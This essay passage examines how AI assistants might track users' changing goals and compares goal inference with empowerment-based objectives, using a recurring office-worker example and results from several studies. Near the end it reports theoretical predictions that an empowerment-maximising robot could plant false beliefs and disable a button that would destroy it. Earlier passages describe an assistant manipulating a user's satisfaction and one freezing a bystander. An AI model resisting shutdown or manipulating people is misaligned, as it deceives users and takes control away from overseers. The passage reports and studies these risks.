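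Any such rule also needs evidence about how people change. *Long-term Measurements* compares three ways to get it. Randomised trials can show that an AI caused a change, but the examples cited in the paper last between three and twelve weeks, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Records of ordinary use can cover much longer periods, but companies hold most of them, and other events in people's lives may explain the changes they show. Simulated users are safe to experiment on but become less realistic as the simulated months pass.

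The paper also points out that a model may confuse the amount of text with the passage of time. If the office worker complained about dancing ten times in one conversation, she might be having a bad evening, but ten complaints over ten weekly conversations suggest that her goal has changed. Periodic questionnaires would help tell these cases apart.

*Long-term Measurements* proposes using long-term measurements as constraints or feedback for training. This could help a model notice gradual harm, but rewarding an assistant for keeping users' goals stable would also reward it for preventing aspiration.

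### Whose judgement should count?

The assistant can ask only the office worker's present self, and letting her decide respects her freedom to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman called Alice who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the present self has authority, Alice gets her meal. But the present self understands a value least when the person is only beginning to learn it. Two frightening lessons may persuade the office worker to give up climbing before she has found out what it offers.

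Her later self will know what climbing is like, but a change in a person can itself make them approve of it. In the same paper, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. Hindsight feedback protects Alice against false promises about results, but not against this, because she judges the results by a standard that the assistant has changed.

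The assistant might instead serve the goals she would have if she were well informed and had thought carefully. Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for humanity as a whole in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. But nobody can ask that version of her what she wants, and there may be more than one such version. A year of reflection among climbers could leave the office worker with different values than a year among new parents. In practice, the assistant would follow its designer's idea of what she would want.

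Agreeing in advance on how goals may change avoids having to choose between the person's earlier and later selves. In January, the office worker and her assistant could agree that it may suggest new activities, must say when it is trying to change her mind, and will review her goals with her every three months. But she could approve every change and still end up with a result she would have rejected in January. She might agree at each review to give up one more regular dinner, and have none left by December. Comparing each review with January as well as with the previous one would reveal the drift. She would still have to decide whether it was an improvement, and by then her standards might have changed too.

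The agreed process seems the best of these, provided that she can stop it at any time and that the assistant counts her aspirations among her present goals. If she says in January that she would like to become someone who enjoys climbing, an assistant that encourages her after a bad third lesson is serving a goal she already has. Bob, by contrast, never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a wish to change, or not to change, in a particular way. Adding such wishes would give the AI a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently. The climber's later verdict would still be useful evidence, particularly if she had also tried other activities and heard the case against climbing.

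This works less well for Paul's cases, in which a person may have no settled wish to become either possible future self. If the office worker asks whether to have a child, she might well endorse either choice afterwards, so a prediction that she will be glad doesn't tell her which to choose. The assistant can tell her what parents and people without children say about their lives, including what they regret, and leave the decision to her.

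## Can an AI help without knowing the goal?

The office worker's sore knee and lack of free evenings hold her back whichever version of "healthy and fit" turns out to be right. An assistant that gets her knee treated and moves a standing meeting out of Tuesday evening helps her whether she ends up dancing, climbing or seeing more of her friends, and still helps if she changes her mind in September. Some researchers want to build assistants that try to increase what people can bring about and leave the choice to them.

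### Measuring what a person can bring about

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state),

where the maximum covers every way she might choose her actions. Roughly, empowerment measures how much her actions can affect what happens. If she can reliably bring about any one of four distinct outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With eight outcomes it is 3 bits.

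Suppose that on Saturday the office worker can manage a flat walk, a swim, dinner with friends or a day at home, which gives her 2 bits. Once her knee has healed, she can also dance, climb, run or walk in the hills, for a total of 3 bits. A second bus route to the same pool adds nothing, because it leads to the same outcome. Unreliable options count for less. If she had only two plans, and each turned into the other 11 per cent of the time, she would have half a bit instead of one.

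### Clearing the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach directly with goal inference. A simulated person stood in a grid, hemmed in by blocks too heavy for them to move, and tried to reach a goal that the assistant couldn't see. One assistant estimated the goal from the person's moves. The other simulated 1,000 possible futures, counted the distinct states they ended in, and moved blocks so as to raise the logarithm of that count. With the person starting in the centre of the grid, 100 trials gave these results:

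| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and nothing moved again. A real person would have complained, and goal inference has improved since 2020, as the Minecraft assistant with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses showed. Still, it makes sense that guessing the goal saves time when the guess is correct but can block what the person wants when it is wrong.

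Du and colleagues also had 20 people play a spacecraft-landing game with help from an AI copilot that wasn't given the landing site. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so the researchers trained the copilot with a bonus for reaching states from which random actions led to widely varying positions. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot, and 17 per cent with one trained without the bonus. The bonus made the craft slower and steadier, which helps wherever the player wants to land.

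*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made the method practical for larger problems. It replaced the maximum in the definition with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and what happens later. The system learns to predict the future twice, once with the person's latest action and once without it. The assistant's reward is how much the action changes the prediction.

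They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 points with the method, 39 when the assistant inferred the partner's reward function, and 69 when it acted at random. In two other kitchens, the scores in the same order were 72, 60 and 59, and 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0. Reward inference was a weak baseline, since it did about as well as acting at random in these two kitchens and much worse in the cramped one.

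Myers and colleagues also prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a person's average reward, which measures how well she gets what she wants, is at least a constant times the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof averages over goals spread evenly across everything that could happen, and it assumes that every state remains reachable. But the office worker has no interest in most of what could happen, and some losses, such as a friendship that has lapsed for good, can't be undone.

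### Finishing the predictable part

With language models, the same idea becomes a rule about when to stop writing. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) cut finished computer programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the rest of each program was. They trained a coding assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, about 80 per cent in their main simulations. The assistant learns to fill in routine code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

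In simulations, this almost tripled the success rate of a language model playing the programmer, compared with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. Eighteen people also tried a version with a much looser threshold alongside an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They preferred the new assistant 78 per cent of the time and accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's. They also deleted less of the suggestions they accepted from the new assistant.

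This is evidence for stopping early on competition-style coding problems. It doesn't show how stopping early compares with goal inference, because none of the other assistants tried to infer a goal. The link to empowerment is also loose, because unpredictability only sets an upper limit on how much a choice matters. For example, a programmer's variable names are hard to predict, but they don't change how the program runs.

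### Which options count?

Before an assistant can count outcomes, somebody has to decide which differences between them matter. Suppose one assistant could give the office worker a watch with 1,024 faces to choose from, and another could give them four different ways to spend Saturday. If the description of the world includes watch faces, the watch counts for 10 bits and the Saturdays for 2.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this gap can be as large as one likes. An assistant maximising empowerment may choose influence over irrelevant details even when the alternative would let the person attain every goal she might have. They also examine *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The quantities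 form a chain:

minimum implied by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

Maximising revelation would rule out the watch, since her choice of face reveals nothing about her goal. But an assistant could also maximise revelation by swapping her options, so that she ends up at the pool whenever she tries to go dancing and at the dance class whenever she tries to swim. An observer could still tell which she wanted, but she would never get it. Of the three, only a high chance of attainment guarantees the other two, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself.

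A measure based on attainment comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They imagine the person pursuing each of many possible goals and estimate her chance C of reaching it, with a discount for delay. With the setting they favour, her power is

log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …).

Four goals that she would certainly reach give 2 bits, as before. Eight goals that she would reach half the time give only 1 bit in total, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

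The probabilities in this measure can also account for human error, so more choice isn't always better. In their model of a fairly error-prone person, someone choosing from six activities picks the one she wants about 60 per cent of the time, which scores 1.1 bits. With twenty activities, she picks it 28 per cent of the time, and the score falls to 0.65 bits. An assistant using this measure would therefore offer her about six activities.

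But the formula gives equal weight to every goal on the list, so being able to hop backwards to work would count as much as being able to walk without pain. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by the AI's current estimate of how likely the person is to have it, which would put the system somewhere between pure empowerment and an assistance game. This brings back some of the guessing, but as long as every plausible goal keeps some weight, a wrong guess is less likely to make the assistant prevent her from getting what she wants.

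### Goals that require giving up options

A couple who have a child can no longer travel wherever they like, so an assistant that protected their options might discourage them from becoming parents. Myers and colleagues use this example to describe perhaps the main risk of their method. The office worker faces a smaller version of this risk if she gives up dancing and swimming to practise climbing.

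Looking further ahead solves part of the problem. After a year of practice she can climb routes that no beginner can, so an assistant that looks that far ahead would count the evenings she commits to practice as an investment. Looking ahead helps less with her promise to walk a charity route with her sister, which is valuable partly because it rules out other plans for the day.

When Du and colleagues gave their spacecraft copilot too large a bonus for keeping options open, it tended to override the player and hover, because landing would have ended the craft's freedom to move.

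An assistant using Heitzig and Potham's measure has a reason to let people commit, because a person can't reach a goal that the assistant always postpones. In one of their models, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and the order can't be reversed. The best policy in that model is to ask for confirmation once and then obey. An assistant maximising plain empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human mistakes.

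Habits are a problem for effective empowerment in particular. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) contrasts it with *potential* empowerment, the most influence a person could have. If the office worker dances every Friday, her effective empowerment on Fridays is zero because her action never varies, however many other things she could do. An assistant maximising effective empowerment would have a reason to disrupt a routine she loves.

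Neither measure would detect value capture. If she came to care only about her step count, she would still have eight possible Saturdays and 3 bits. Sharma and colleagues define "empowerment" differently, focusing on whether people's judgements and actions fit their own values. By that definition, losing a skill to a machine doesn't necessarily disempower someone, but adopting an AI's view of what matters could.

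### Other people's options

Giving one person more options can leave others with fewer. An assistant that reserves the best squash court every evening, in case its user wants to play, takes it from everyone else at the club.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured this in small grids that a user and a bystander shared. They trained assistants to help only the user, then checked whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less influence.

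| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The methods did not differ significantly in the first two rows. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment assistant's calculations already allowed for random movement. That explanation depends on how they set up the calculations, so it gives little reason to expect the empowerment assistant to treat bystanders better in other settings.

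They also tried adding the two people's empowerment together. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Addition also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh another's loss. Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that limits this. On one setting, if two people have 1 bit of power each and one loses hers, no increase in the other's power can make up for it.

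### When is this safer than a guess?

Empowerment is itself a proxy, since the office worker wants a good year rather than many possible years. But an assistant has to act on something, so the useful comparison is between empowerment and the goal the assistant would otherwise have guessed.

Suppose the assistant can either pay for a woman's six-month climbing course or arrange treatment for her knee. The course is worth 10 if she wants to climb and −10 if she doesn't. The treatment is worth 4 either way. The course has the higher expected value only if the assistant is more than 70 per cent sure that she wants to climb. If it is 90 per cent sure but wrong, she loses six months, whereas treating her knee first when she does want to climb would delay the course.

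Empowerment is the gentler proxy because the treatment is useful for many goals and rules out none of them. It loses this advantage if her goal requires a commitment, her options come at someone else's expense, or the assistant searches so hard for extra options that it ends up with ones like watch faces. Heitzig and Potham propose only *soft* maximisation, in which the AI favours higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest, because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, offers the "cautious assessment" that this might be safer than having an AI maximise utility directly, though the case for it is still mainly theoretical.

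The theory also predicts some unwelcome behaviour. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another when that helped them coordinate. It might also resist being switched off, because that reduces a person's power if she can do more with its help than without it. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it. Destroying the robot does the most harm to someone who has come to depend on it, so Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it might fail at any time. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage without it.

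### Acting, advising and staying silent

An assistant that leaves choices to the user still has to decide when to act on its own. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that it do almost everything itself when a task is routine, low-risk and reversible. For health, learning and other serious matters, they want it to explain, get consent or bring in another person. They give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The patient may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or be refusing the drug on purpose, and another reminder is a good response only if the patient forgot.

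By this standard, the office worker's assistant could rebook a cancelled physiotherapy session without asking, as long as she can change the time. Before she signs up for the climbing course, it should tell her which evenings she would lose and let her decide. A standard for the assistant's role could set these defaults for all users, and she could adjust her own.

An assistant should often stay silent, because even a suggestion the programmer ignores takes her time to read. For this reason, one of Ellis and colleagues' measures gives less credit for a correct program the more text the programmer had to read or write. In their study with people, participants preferred the new assistant, which made about 208 suggestions per person, to the other, which made about 333. At the reported acceptance rates, they accepted roughly 17 of the new assistant's suggestions and had to pass over about 190,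 while with the other they accepted roughly 21 and had to pass over about 310.

Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that take predictable actions on a person's behalf. That would suit the office worker if the agent renewed her bus pass. But she may also predictably cancel her dance class whenever it rains. An assistant that cancelled it for her would save her a moment's effort but remove her chance to go after all. To treat the two cases differently, the assistant would need to know which habits she wants to keep, and therefore something about her goal.
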